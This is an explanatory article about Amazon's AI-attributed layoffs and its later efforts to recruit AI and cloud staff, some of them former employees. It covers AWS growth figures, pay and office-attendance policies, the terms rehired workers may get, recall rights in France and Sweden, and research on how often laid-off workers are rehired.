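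Between May 2023 and October 2026, companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs, according to a count by two economists at Goldman Sachs, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, that Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's figures from 2023 to October 2026 add up to about 193,000. The two totals are close, but both depend on employers naming AI as the reason, so both will be too high if employers exaggerate.

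Goldman also used a model to estimate the effect without relying on announcements. As of June 2026, it estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net of about 11,000 jobs a month. The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it makes sense that the model's estimate is higher, since companies can also employ fewer people by freezing hiring or not replacing those who leave, without announcing a layoff.

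The bank also found that industries using more AI tended to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. The relationship was statistically significant. This is better evidence than a press release, but Amazon's industry both uses more AI than most and hired heavily after the pandemic. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with 25% of all US workplaces, and Axios noted in 2025 that the technology industry still had a "hiring hangover". Unless Goldman's economists adjusted for that, some of the apparent effect of AI could be companies correcting their earlier hiring.

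Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Her statement is compatible with Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month, which is a small number in a country with more than 150 million jobs. The same Goldman note estimated that data center construction jobs had grown by 319,000 more than the wider construction trend since 2022. Building data centers may so far have affected employment more than AI software has.

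### Why employers' reasons are weak evidence

An executive who blames AI for a layoff can sound forward-looking to investors and avoid admitting that the company hired too many people or that sales are poor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that after Amazon's October announcement, Andy Challenger expected other companies to "jump on the bandwagon" and present their layoffs as part of a period of change. Other executives have reasons not to mention AI, since doing so can frighten the remaining staff and attract politicians' attention. Amazon sells AI tools through AWS, so crediting them with large savings would be good advertising, but it also needs its employees to adopt those tools willingly.

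Even an honest executive may not know whether AI caused the cuts. Showing that it caused a layoff requires knowing whether the role would have survived without AI, which nobody can observe. At a company as large as Amazon, hundreds of managers choose which roles to cut, and their reasons may range from a new coding tool to a budget target.

Amazon's case also shows how much national counts of AI layoffs depend on interpretation. A researcher who relied on Jassy's remark would exclude the October cuts, while one who relied on Galetti's message might include them. Those 14,000 roles equal about 7% of Goldman's total. In April 2026, Andy Challenger said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking "the money for those roles". That may well be true of Amazon, but shifting money from jobs to AI does not show that AI can do the work.

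### What the new recruiting implies

Amazon's attempts to rehire former AI staff in August 2026 don't show that AI had failed to replace other workers. A company could use agents to do the work of ten analysts and hire two engineers to build and maintain the agents. Jassy's memo predicted this kind of change, with fewer people in some jobs and more in others.

Hiring for the *same* jobs would be more revealing. Suppose Amazon had cut a team's junior engineers because it expected AI to write their code, then hired junior engineers for that team nine months later. That would suggest that AI could not yet do the work managers had expected it to do. The finance recruiter's email comes closest to an example, since Amazon had cut finance directors in January and one of its finance organizations was hiring again later in the year. But the email concerned one person, who had probably resigned, and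 finance teams have vacancies for many ordinary reasons.

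## Why is Amazon hiring AI and cloud staff while it cuts other jobs?

Amazon is hiring AI and cloud staff mainly because AWS is growing much faster than the rest of the company. Amazon has also had trouble recruiting AI specialists, partly because of how it pays them and where it wants them to work. Transferring people whose roles it cut could fill only some of the openings, since many of them probably had the wrong skills or left before the new jobs existed.

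### What the AI agent organization builds

AWS chief executive Matt Garman created the AI agent organization in March 2025 and put Swami Sivasubramanian, then its vice president of AI and data, in charge. Garman wrote to staff that agents could be "the next multi-billion business for AWS", according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS forms new group focused on agentic AI* (2025). Sivasubramanian was to report directly to Garman, so the organization is part of the cloud division and separate from the AGI organization, which lost staff in July 2026.

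AWS presented its first big set of agent products at a New York event in July 2025. Del Rey (2025) wrote in *Amazon's AWS has joined the AI agent craze* that Sivasubramanian's task was to convince businesses that agents were here to stay. That September, Amazon hired two senior executives to help build developer tools and infrastructure for agents, according to Reportify's *Amazon bolsters AI agent push with new executive hires*.

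The products of Sivasubramanian's organization include Kiro, a coding tool, and Amazon Quick, which searches a user's email, calendar and documents and carries out tasks in them. In late July 2026, GeekWire reported that the organization would also take on "emerging technologies". One of these is AWS Context, a service that maps how a company's data fits together so that agents can look things up in it. Recruiters emailed former AI staff in August, so the added work may have created some of the vacancies.

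AWS customers can build agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. AWS therefore probably needs people who train large models less than it needs engineers who can connect a model to other software and test what it does. It also wants people who can prove that software behaves correctly. In May 2026 it hired Shawn Bice, a former Microsoft security executive, to lead a group that uses mathematics to verify what agents do.

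Sivasubramanian told GeekWire that the bottleneck is now writing the right specification and tests, rather than the time it takes to build something. He learned this when he used Kiro to rebuild a piece of AWS infrastructure that had taken him and a colleague four months nearly 20 years earlier. He spent four nights correcting the agent step by step, then gave it a proper specification and a way to test its own work, and it finished in about two hours. This is only an anecdote, and he sells the tool, but it suggests why Amazon would value engineers who already know how its systems are meant to behave.

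Job titles matter less in the organization than they used to. Product managers increasingly write code, and engineers make product decisions. Sivasubramanian said teams of six to eight can now do projects that once took 30 to 40 people. About six engineers started the Quick desktop app in late January 2026, and Amazon released it on 28 April.

Another six engineers rebuilt the software that runs AI models for customers of Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from many developers. They finished in 76 days, while Amazon had expected the job to take 30 developers at least a year. They therefore used about 1/24 of the planned labor. However, the comparison is with an estimate, not a real project, and companies tend to publicize their best cases. Sivasubramanian put the median productivity gain at 4.5 times for teams across Amazon that reorganized their work around AI.

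The organization is still recruiting even though small teams can do so much. Sivasubramanian's explanation is that the same number of people now take on more projects. This would make Amazon choosier about each hire, since one weak engineer matters more in a team of six than in a team of 40. The organization may also have fewer vacancies than readers would expect from the headlines about AI jobs.

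### How fast AWS is growing

Amazon's growth was uneven in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, according to results it published on 29 October (Amazon, 2026).

| Part of Amazon | Sales | Growth over a year | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America (mostly retail) | $112.9 billion | 6% | $8.7 billion |
| International (mostly retail) | $43.1 billion | 5% | $1.6 billion |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion |

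AWS brought in 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating profit. It also accounted for about $13 billion, or 60%, of the $21.7 billion growth in total sales. The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, exaggerates the 60% figure. Amazon held the sale in the second quarter of 2026 in most large countries, but entirely in the third quarter in 2025. Adjusted for the shift, AWS accounted for about 45% of the growth, still twice its share of sales.

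AWS also has a large backlog of contracts that customers have signed for services it has not yet delivered. *Amazon's (NASDAQ: AMZN) $578 Billion Backlog Anchors Bull Case* (Prior, 2026) reports that the backlog had reached $578 billion. That is 17% more than a quarter earlier, when it was $496 billion, according to *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026). The backlog now equals about three years of sales at the current rate.

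Much of this work may depend on whether a few AI companies can pay. OpenAI alone has signed deals with Amazon for computing power worth up to $100 billion, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

Amazon is spending heavily to meet the demand. In February it planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) for 2026. It raised the figure to $220 billion in July, and Jassy confirmed that number in October (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The total also covers robots and satellites. It is 72% more than the $128 billion Amazon spent in 2025, and Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

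These figures show why Amazon would favor AWS when adding staff, but they don't show how many people it needs. A data center employs few office workers relative to its cost, and AWS can sell 39% more without employing 39% more people. Its most obvious shortage is of computing capacity. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Jassy said customers had booked this capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027.

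However, that shortage can make certain engineers extremely valuable. Suppose half of the $220 billion goes to AI data centers. If a team found a way to get 1% more work out of them, the improvement would be worth roughly $1.1 billion, enough to cover very high salaries for a few specialists. Amazon could hire that team while removing a layer of managers elsewhere in the company.

Demand for agents is also growing quickly. Millward reports that tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents. In the third quarter they deployed twice as many agents as in the previous three quarters combined. Many of these agents may be small experiments, but AWS still needs people to keep the platform running and help customers use it.

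### Why Amazon has struggled to recruit AI staff

In late 2024, human resources staff at Amazon wrote an internal document about the company's trouble hiring people for generative AI in its businesses outside retail, including AWS and the AGI organization. They attributed the trouble to "location, compensation, and Amazon's perceived lag in the space". Business Insider's *Amazon has mostly sat out the AI talent war* (2025) made the document public the following August.

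Amazon sets a fixed salary band for each role, and the HR staff wrote that its "egalitarian philosophy" left offers "below par" compared with those of top rivals. It had not raised the bands for several important types of job in years. Amazon had already tried to address complaints about salaries in 2022 by raising its maximum base salary for corporate employees from $160,000 to $350,000 (Ali, 2022, *How Amazon Is Fighting To Compete For Top Talent*), but a higher maximum does little for an engineer whose band stays the same.

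Amazon also pays much of its compensation in stock, and employees receive most of it late. If a four-year grant of $400,000 pays out 5% in the first year, 15% in the second and 40% in each of the last two, someone who leaves after two years gets $80,000. An even schedule would give them $200,000. A signing bonus can make up the difference, but a rival that pays sooner still has an advantage with people who expect to change jobs often. Many people in AI probably expect to, because a new company in the field can become a leader within two years.

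The location complaint was mostly about Amazon's "hub" policy, which required employees to move to a central office or risk losing their jobs. The HR staff wrote that hubs "constrain market availability". The document predates the five-day office rule, so it is not direct evidence about that rule. But an Amazon recruiter told Business Insider that more candidates had begun turning down offers because of its office requirements, even when a rival paid less. Bloomberg had also reported that Oracle hired more than 600 Amazon employees in two years, helped by Amazon's strict attendance rules.

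Amazon's reputation in AI was harder to fix. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that Amazon had a much lower retention rate for engineers than Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. Jarod Reyes, who runs SignalFire's developer community, said engineers were "voting with their feet". People leave for many reasons, so the retention figures alone can't show that the engineers who left objected to Amazon's position in AI.

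Amazon first told Business Insider that it was flexible on pay and working arrangements to attract AI staff. Hours later, a spokesperson called the article's premise "wrong", without explaining why, and said Amazon wanted "missionaries" who cared about inventing things for customers. The first answer fits better with the document, which included plans to revise pay and location policy and to explore more "location-flexible" roles.

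Amazon also planned recruiting teams dedicated to generative AI inside units such as AWS. The emails from the AI agent organization's recruiters in August 2026 look like something such a team would send, though the plan may not have led to them. Several people told Business Insider in August 2025 that Amazon had not formally changed its pay guidelines. It could still have made exceptions for a few people it especially wanted.

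The document was more than a year and a half old when those emails went out, and some of its complaints may be out of date. In July 2025 a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Jassy about the Wall Street view that AWS was falling behind in AI. By October 2026 AWS was growing at its fastest rate in almost five years. Amazon is probably more attractive now than in 2024 to engineers who want to build agents for large businesses, but it may not be to researchers who want to train leading models. Amazon was winding down most of its Nova models by July 2026, according to a Business Insider report that GeekWire cites.

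### Senior departures and rival offers

Several senior people left during 2025. Vasi Philomin, a vice president who helped create Bedrock, left in June after eight years, according to Benzinga's *Amazon Loses Top AI Leader In High-Stakes Talent Shuffle*. An Amazon spokesman responded that other AWS vice presidents also worked on generative AI (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Rami Sinno, a chip designer, also left.

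In December 2025, Jassy announced the departure of Rohit Prasad, who had led the AGI organization. Fortune (2025) called the departure somewhat surprising because Prasad had just presented the latest Nova models at AWS's annual conference, but noted that reports over the previous two years had described Amazon's AGI work as struggling. None of these accounts gives pay or attendance as the reason for a departure, so they are weak evidence for the document's explanation. Still, losing well-known leaders can make it harder to recruit people who wanted to work for them.

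Amazon also hired senior people, sometimes through deals with their companies. In 2024 it brought in David Luan, chief executive of the startup Adept, through a licensing agreement. Pieter Abbeel joined through Amazon's acquisition of the robotics company Covariant, and by July 2026 he was leading Amazon's research on frontier models. Deals like these can get around fixed salary bands because some of the money goes to the company and its investors.

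Amazon's rivals were bidding for the same people. Business Insider reported that Meta had hired prominent staff from Scale AI, Apple and OpenAI, while Google and OpenAI remained top destinations for AI experts. Pay for the best AI experts had risen sharply, according to CP24 (2025). Matching every offer might have been a mistake, since some of Meta's highly paid recruits had already left by August 2025.

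Most of these rivals are also Amazon's partners. OpenAI and Meta signed new agreements with AWS in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by mid-2025. An engineer who leaves AWS for Anthropic may therefore help increase demand for AWS's data centers, but the loss would still hurt the team that has to replace the engineer.

### Recruiting people laid off by Meta

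AWS has also tried to recruit people laid off by other companies. At an internal meeting in 2026, its chief marketing officer, Julia White, asked employees to contact workers who had recently lost their jobs at Meta. Business Insider reviewed a recording of the meeting, according to Particle.news' *AWS Marketing Chief Urges Staff to Recruit Laid-Off Meta Employees*. The University of Ottawa noted that Meta was cutting 10% of its workforce that year while investing heavily in AI.

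White said that AWS marketing had about 160 open positions and that filling them faster was a top priority because its teams were losing people to a strong job market. She said pay was one factor in the departures but not the main one. Amazon said it reviews pay to stay competitive.

AWS's shortage of marketers is harder to explain than a shortage of AI engineers, because it came only a year or so after AWS cut marketing jobs. The layoffs in July 2025 may have affected hundreds of people, with marketing and outreach roles hit hardest, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon's AI Revolution Leaves Some AWS Workers Behind* (2025).

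AWS may have cut too many marketing jobs. Or it may have cut the right number and then lost more people than it expected, perhaps partly because the layoffs made the remaining staff look for safer jobs. The work may also have changed, since AWS hoped to gain AI expertise from Meta's former employees. The 160 vacancies don't show which explanation is right unless the size of the department is known, because a large department always has some open positions. But if the new jobs closely resemble those AWS cut in 2025, that would be better evidence of a mistaken layoff than anything in the emails to former AI staff.

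People who have lost their jobs are attractive to a company that wants to avoid a bidding war, because they don't need persuading to leave an employer and no current employer will raise their pay to keep them. This includes people Amazon itself laid off. Former employees who resigned over pay or location would be harder to recruit, because they would be returning to much the same conditions they left.

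### Why internal transfers leave gaps

Amazon had a limited number of openings for the people whose roles it cut in January 2026, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Even a company with thousands of openings can't necessarily place thousands of people, because their skills may not fit the jobs. A recruiter or tax specialist would need years of training to take over the software that runs Bedrock's models, while Sivasubramanian's teams expect to release a product in months.

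Seniority can be an obstacle even for people with the right background. Many of the people Amazon cut had manager-level titles, and an organization with teams of six to eight doesn't need many people whose main job is managing other managers. Some of those cut could go back to writing code, but they might have to accept a lower grade, which could mean lower pay under fixed salary bands.

Amazon's hiring of junior staff is harder to explain. Platformer reports that Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns and junior employees, and Garman has called replacing junior staff with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard". Yet many of the engineers Amazon cut in January 2026 were junior. A lack of skills can't explain much of this, since an engineer with a year at Amazon should be able to do most of what a new graduate does. Many of the interns will leave after a few months, and Amazon may be hiring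 the junior employees for other teams or cities. It may also prefer new people to some of those it had.

Separate budgets help explain how Amazon can hire and cut staff at the same time. Large companies usually give each unit its own limit on staff, so a retail manager who has to cut ten roles must still do so when AWS has vacancies. Limits can also differ within AWS. In November 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that a hiring freeze would cover most parts of AWS, which left room for others to keep recruiting. Senior executives could in principle move people and money together, but they would have to know what thousands of employees can do, and the receiving teams would usually still want to interview the people being moved.

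Location also limits transfers. When Amazon cut AGI staff in July 2026, it confirmed that it was closing the organization's San Francisco site. Someone who worked there might be well qualified for a vacancy in Seattle but unable to move their family within 90 days.

Timing is probably the most innocent reason Amazon would lay someone off and later invite them back. Most US employees whose roles it cut in January could look for another job inside the company until late April, three months before Sivasubramanian's organization took on its wider responsibilities. An applied scientist laid off in January could not have transferred to a job that didn't exist until August, but Amazon could invite that person to apply as a former employee.

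Most of the US-based AGI staff cut in July could still apply as internal candidates while the agent organization was expanding, so timing can't explain a failure to place the AGI staff. GeekWire reports that the two organizations operate independently, which may have made transfers harder. If only a few of the AGI staff moved across, the likely reasons would be a mismatch of skills or location, or poor coordination.

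## What is a laid-off worker offered on return?

Amazon offers laid-off workers a chance to apply for a new job. It has not publicly promised to restore their old level, pay, stock or years of service, or to give them a shorter interview. Corporate employees who return must also accept the return-to-office rule. Most US workers have no legal right to priority over other applicants, although laid-off workers in France and Sweden do for a limited time.

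### Earlier returns to Amazon

AWS said that in October 2022 it was on course to rehire more than twice as many former employees that year as in 2021. It gave no numbers, so the increase could have been dozens of people or thousands. Most of the people in the article had chosen to leave, and at least one came back to a much bigger job. Adam Selipsky left as a vice president in 2016 and returned as chief executive of AWS in 2021.

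After the layoffs of early 2023, an employee at a staff meeting asked AWS personnel executive Ian Wilson about rehiring the people who had lost their jobs. Wilson replied that "so many of those folks are eligible to rehire" and asked how Amazon could "proactively extend an invitation" to those ready to return, according to Gizmodo. He also called rehiring "top of mind", but Amazon had a hiring freeze at the time. A spokesperson said the quotes lacked context. Since Wilson was still asking how to invite laid-off people back, Amazon probably had no organized way of doing so.

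Some laid-off workers returned anyway. Paige Cipriani lost her job in the January 2023 layoffs and was back about four months later, according to The Tribune. She rejoined her old social marketing team in a newly opened position covering a different line of business. The newspaper called it a senior role. In her own post, Cipriani gave her new title as product marketing manager but didn't mention her pay or whether the job was a promotion.

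Her case shows that a quick return was possible, even to the same team. It also shows that a rehire doesn't prove a layoff was a mistake, since Amazon hired her for different work.

### Offers of contract work

Other people laid off in 2023 were invited back on worse terms. In *Laid off by Big Tech, then recruited for contract work*, published in The Seattle Times that spring, Rosenblatt reported that outside recruiting agencies were asking them to return to their old employers as contractors, with an end date, lower pay, no benefits and no stock. Several recruiters looking for people with Amazon experience contacted one worker whom Amazon had laid off in January. The worker told one of them that "if they want an engineer, they can just not fire me later this month". The reply suggests that the worker was still on Amazon's payroll when an agency began offering them Amazon work.

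It isn't clear that Amazon asked for these approaches. Lawrence Dearth, president of the staffing company Insight Global, said a recruiter may send one résumé to 10 or 15 companies, which may happen to include the worker's last employer. But Nabeel Chowdhury of the recruiting firm 24 Seven Talent said technology companies often request their former workers, especially for contracts that need a quick start. Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits the message that asked the former Amazon worker about a contract there.

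Amazon replied that it may use contractors for short projects or specialized skills and that they are not meant to replace full-time employees. It said it couldn't comment on the message without more information. Albert Squiers, a recruiter at Fuel Talent, said companies budget separately for staff and contractors. A manager who has lost an engineer to a staffing cut may therefore still have money to pay a contractor for some of the same work, whatever the company's policy.

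The 2026 emails, by contrast, came from Amazon's own recruiters, and none of the accounts mentions contract work. Still, contract offers may have become more common in the fields where Amazon is hiring. OPB's *From coder to shuttle driver* (2026) reported that contract work was growing in Seattle, partly because the AI and cloud skills a company wants in a permanent employee may change within a year or two. Anyone invited to "return to Amazon" may want to check which company would employ them.

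### Eligibility and first contact

Amazon tells former warehouse workers on a public web page that they can "get rehired faster than before". For corporate employees, the closest thing to a public rule is Silva's statement, reported by Business Standard, that laid-off people can be eligible for rehire, depending on current hiring needs.

Neither Silva nor Wilson explained what would make a laid-off person ineligible. A poor performance record is the obvious possibility, since a manager who has to cut three people from a team of ten may well choose the weakest three. They would count as laid off because Amazon removed their roles, but the next manager might not want them either. The finance recruiter's email went to someone who had left on good terms, which suggests that Amazon's recruiters have some information about how a person left.

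Former employees can also apply without an invitation. Laid-off workers still in the 90-day internal search have an advantage over them, because in October 2025 Amazon promised priority to internal candidates but not to people who had already left. A laid-off engineer who sees a suitable vacancy on day 85 would therefore do better to apply before the 90 days end.

Some vacancies advertised online may not be real. A former employee of Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery service, lost their job in January 2023 and then saw the same job advertised on other companies' job sites. Amazon told Rosenblatt that those listings were not legitimate and had not appeared on its own site. A former employee who gets an unexpected message about a job can look for the vacancy on Amazon's site before replying.

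Meta went further than Amazon appears to have. After its own large layoffs, it built an "alumni portal" for people who wanted to return, according to Thier's (2023) Fortune article, *The laid-off masses have a message for Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Benioff*.

### The interview

An ordinary applicant goes through four steps, according to AWS's hiring guide. The guide was written when the pandemic had moved interviews online, so some details may have changed.

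1. The applicant chooses a job and applies online.
2. Depending on the job, the applicant takes one or more assessments. A questionnaire about working style takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a simulation of the job's tasks takes 20 to 60 minutes.
3. A phone interview covers the applicant's experience and how they handled particular situations. AWS tries to reply within two business days.
4. The applicant has a series of interviews, which Amazon calls a loop, with specialists, future colleagues and a "bar raiser". The bar raiser is a neutral interviewer whose job is to think about Amazon's long-term interests, since a manager with an urgent vacancy may be tempted to settle for whoever is available.

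The guide doesn't describe a shorter hiring process for former employees. The only evidence of one is the finance recruiter's offer of a single brief interview round, which would presumably replace most of the third and fourth steps. Whether that round would include a bar raiser is unknown.

A shorter interview makes sense for someone returning to similar work, because Amazon already has their performance reviews, which should be better evidence of how they work than an hour of questions. The case is weaker for a retail engineer applying to build AI agents, because old reviews are little help in judging whether the person can do the new job. The person may also have been away for years.

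Thier cites a Microsoft employee who wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that several engineers laid off during the recession of the late 2000s had rejoined about a year later, some after interviews that were only a formality. This is one anonymous person's memory of another company, so a former Amazon employee would still be wise to prepare for an interview.

### Level, pay and stock

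Amazon has not published a rule on the level or pay of returning corporate employees. Their pay probably depends mostly on Amazon's fixed salary bands. Someone who returns at their old level would presumably get an offer within the band for that level, while someone who has gained experience elsewhere could argue for a higher level.

People who resigned and later returned to their old employers earned about 25% more than when they left, according to the research firm Visier. IT Brew's *Laid-off Big Tech workers are getting invited to return* reported the figure, which comes from a study of many industries between January 2019 and April 2022. Some had been away for up to three years and would probably have had raises if they had stayed. A 25% increase over three years is less than 8% a year.

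The figure is a poor guide for laid-off workers in any case. Someone who resigned usually has another job and can refuse a weak offer, but a laid-off worker whose severance is about to run out may have to accept one. Andrea Derler, who worked on the study, told IT Brew that she did not think the positive story about boomerang employees could apply to people who had been laid off.

Stock could make a bigger difference than salary. Amazon's help page for job applicants mentions restricted stock units (promises of future shares) in offer letters, so a returning worker's offer can presumably include a new grant. Workers who leave normally lose any shares they have not yet received, and Amazon has not said that it restores them.

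In the earlier example, a $400,000 grant pays out 5%, 15%, 40% and 40% over four years. If Amazon laid off a worker with that grant after two years and rehired them with a new grant of the same size and schedule, they would receive $20,000 in stock in their first year back, instead of the $160,000 they would have received in their third year had they stayed. A signing bonus could cover the $140,000 difference, but the worker would have to negotiate for it. They might well accept a higher salary without noticing that their total pay had fallen.

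### Past service and severance

It is also unclear whether Amazon counts a returning worker's earlier years of service, which could affect their severance in another layoff. In the cuts of 2022 and early 2023, Amazon's severance was a week's base pay for each half-year of service, capped at 20 weeks, according to Fortune (2022). Under that formula, someone with eight years of service received 16 weeks of pay. If they came back and lost their job again a year later, they would get 18 weeks if Amazon counted all nine years, but two weeks if it counted only the last one. Amazon may have changed the formula since then, and it might reasonably refuse to pay twice for the same eight years.

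Fortune also reported that employees kept receiving shares on their normal vesting schedule during the weeks covered by severance. One former employee said that people who had received signing and relocation bonuses did not have to repay them.

Some employers' severance plans require a rehired worker to repay the part that covers weeks after the new start date. If Amazon has such a rule, someone who received 16 weeks of severance and returned after six could owe ten weeks of pay. The severance agreement should include any such rule, so it is worth reading before choosing a start date.

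Brian Swider, a management professor at the University of Florida who studies boomerang employees, told IT Brew that laid-off workers should ask why the company wants them back, why it let them go, and what guarantees they can get about the new terms. I would also ask about the stock schedule and the service date, since a recruiter may not raise either.

### The return-to-office rule

Amazon's five-day office rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and was unchanged in September 2026, according to Ramesh. The finance recruiter's question about remote work therefore shouldn't lead anyone to expect a remote job.

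This is a large change for people who left several years ago and remember a less strict employer. AWS's 2022 article listed remote work and flexibility among the main reasons to return. Hermann Schloss, who had worked in AWS's Luxembourg offices before leaving, said he now had a home office and appreciated the company's support for hybrid work.

People laid off since October 2025 had already worked under the rule, but it can still be an obstacle if they have moved or the new job is in another city. Amazon's October 2025 notice to Washington state listed 116 remote workers, so some exceptions existed after the rule took effect. A returning worker can ask for an exception, but it is safer to get it in writing before giving up another job.

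### Would laid-off workers go back?

Thier reported that in a 2023 poll by Glassdoor, a site for employer reviews and job listings, 58% of about 6,000 professionals said they would never return to a company that had laid them off. If the other 42% would at least consider it, that share seems high given how insulting a layoff can feel.

Technology workers were slightly more willing to return than average, at 46% compared with 42%, though Thier's wording, "just 46%," makes them sound reluctant. Men were a little more open to returning than women, and older workers more than younger ones.

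The respondents chose to answer a Glassdoor poll, so they may not represent workers in general. Someone who is angry with a former employer has more reason than most to visit a site for reviewing employers, which would make the 58% too high, and a sample of 6,000 doesn't correct for that. The question was also hypothetical, and people can refuse an imaginary job more easily than a real one when they need the income.

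How people respond to recruiters may be better evidence. About 35% of people usually answered messages from Chowdhury's firm, but nearly 50% did during the layoffs of 2023. Those messages were not only about returning to a former employer. Chowdhury said some laid-off people were grateful for the contact and others called it insensitive.

Willingness to return also depends on the terms. A former Microsoft worker told Rosenblatt that they had loved the company and would have been open to another internal job, but refused to go back as a contractor for half the pay. That person might have told Glassdoor "never" or "yes", depending on which offer they had in mind.

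The job market in 2026 probably made more people willing to return. OPB reported in March that Seattle technology workers who still had jobs were staying in them even when they wanted to leave. Resentment of one employer also doesn't necessarily drive people out of the field. University of Washington researchers followed 29 laid-off US technology workers for five weeks and found that many considered the work unfulfilling but still planned to stay in the industry, according to UW News (2025). The group was small, and the researchers studied attitudes to technology work rather than to a particular employer.

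### Rights of recall

A right of recall gives laid-off workers first consideration when their employer hires again. In the United States it usually comes from a union contract, which may require a company to call people back in order of seniority. Most private-sector workers have no such contract, and Amazon's US office workers generally don't either. The WARN Act requires Amazon to give notice of a large layoff but doesn't require it to rehire anyone.

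There are a few exceptions. In 2021, for example, California gave recall rights to hotel, airport and building-service workers who had lost their jobs because of the pandemic, but those rights would not help a laid-off software engineer. Discrimination law still applies, so Amazon can't reject a former employee because of their race or sex.

By law, laid-off workers in France and Sweden have priority for rehiring. The French rule is in article L1233-45 of the Labour Code, and the Swedish one is in sections 25 to 27 of the Employment Protection Act.

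| | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Employees dismissed for economic reasons | Employees dismissed for lack of work, usually with more than 12 months' employment in the past three years |
| How long it lasts | One year from the end of the contract | From the notice of dismissal until nine months after the job ends |
| What the worker must do | Ask for priority within that year | Notify the employer of the claim |
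| Which jobs it covers | Available jobs that match the worker's qualifications | Jobs in the operation where the person worked and for which they are sufficiently qualified |

Suppose Amazon laid off three engineers, in Seattle, Paris and Stockholm, with all three jobs ending on 30 April 2026. In August, the engineer in Seattle would have depended on Amazon choosing to email them. The engineer in Paris could have asked for priority for rehiring and kept it until the end of April 2027, and Amazon's French company would have had to tell them about any suitable opening. The engineer in Stockholm would have had priority until the end of January 2027.

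These rights are limited. They generally apply only to the company that employed the person, so an opening in Seattle wouldn't help the engineer in Paris. They also don't restore the person's old pay or grade. In Sweden, a worker who turns down a reasonable offer loses the priority. In France, an employer that ignores the rule may have to pay the worker compensation, normally at least one month's salary, which is a small sum for a company of Amazon's size.

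Still, under the European rules, a qualified worker who claims priority would not depend on a recruiter remembering them.

### Workers on H-1B visas

Laid-off workers on temporary visas may not be able to wait for an invitation to return. Federal rules normally give workers on the H-1B, the most common US work visa for skilled foreigners, up to 60 days after their job ends to find another employer willing to sponsor them, change to another immigration status or leave the country. The period is shorter if their permitted stay runs out first.

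Amazon relies heavily on workers with H-1B visas. It filed more than 26,000 petitions to hire or rehire them between 2009 and late 2022, according to The Star's *For some foreign workers, Seattle tech layoffs can mean a forced exit* (2022). One person can account for several petitions, so the number of workers was lower. Washington state does not record job losses by visa status, and employers rarely publish that breakdown, so nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the 30,000 people laid off were visa holders.

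The 60 days usually begin when the worker's paid employment ends, so people in Amazon's 90-day search get extra time. Someone who received notice on 28 January 2026 and left on 28 April would have had until about 27 June. When the AI agent organization's recruiters wrote to former employees in August, that person would have needed a new sponsor or another legal status to still be in the country. Someone who left Amazon in late June would have had until late August.

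Amazon could still rehire an H-1B worker who had gone home. Workers who have already counted toward the annual limit on H-1B visas can generally use the rest of their six years without entering the lottery again. But Amazon would have to file a new petition, and the worker might have to move a family across the world for the second time in a year. Contract work through an agency would be harder still, because the agency would normally have to sponsor the visa.

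## How often do companies rehire people they laid off?

Large companies rehire about one in 20 of the people they lay off, according to the best available figure. Most of the much higher figures measure something else, such as the share of new hires who were returning employees (35% in the United States, according to one finding).

### Two different rates

The share of laid-off workers a company rehires differs from the share of its new hires who used to work there. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people and then hires 200. Of the 200, 50 had been laid off by the company, 20 had resigned from it, and the other 130 have never worked there. The company has rehired 5% of the people it laid off, but 35% of its new hires are boomerang employees.

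The 5% figure is the relevant one for a laid-off worker who wants to know the odds of going back. The 35% is the share of hires who are former employees, so it would rise if the company hired fewer outsiders, even if no more former employees came back.

News stories often give the two rates close together. Business Insider's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* gives a rate for laid-off workers and then one for new hires. It calls them separate findings, but a quick reader could mistake the second for an update of the first. The research firm Visier has published both kinds of figure. One study found that a third of hires over three years were boomerang employees, according to Fortune (2022), and a later one found that companies rehired about 5.3% of the people they had laid off.

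### Visier's figure for laid-off workers

Visier got the 5.3% from data on 2.4 million employees at 142 large organizations around the world. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* stresses that the data came from company records rather than human resources managers' impressions. That is a strength, since few managers could say from memory how many of the people they laid off had later returned to another department.

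Visier used data from 2018 to 2024 and counted people who returned within 15 months, according to Business Insider. Visier's article says they were "eventually" rehired, which is misleading because someone laid off in January 2023 and rehired in August 2026 would not count. Those who returned came back after just under six months on average, and most were back within ten months.

The rehire rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios it was hard to tell what was driving the increase. Visier's data are too limited to support the headline. By Challenger's count, about nine-tenths of the US job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023 were announced after the data ended.

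Among laid-off workers, the rehire rate was 120% higher for high performers than for other employees, 68% higher for managers than for non-managers, and 42% higher for people with 10 to 15 years at the company than for those with shorter or longer service. Most high performers still didn't return. If they made up a fifth of the people laid off, about 9% of them returned, compared with 4% of the others.

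Visier takes the high number of rehired managers as evidence that companies still need them. That may be true, but managers may also be rehired because they tend to know more of the people who make hiring decisions. Visier also writes that layoffs hit these three groups hardest, but its figures are for rehiring and don't show who was most likely to lose a job.

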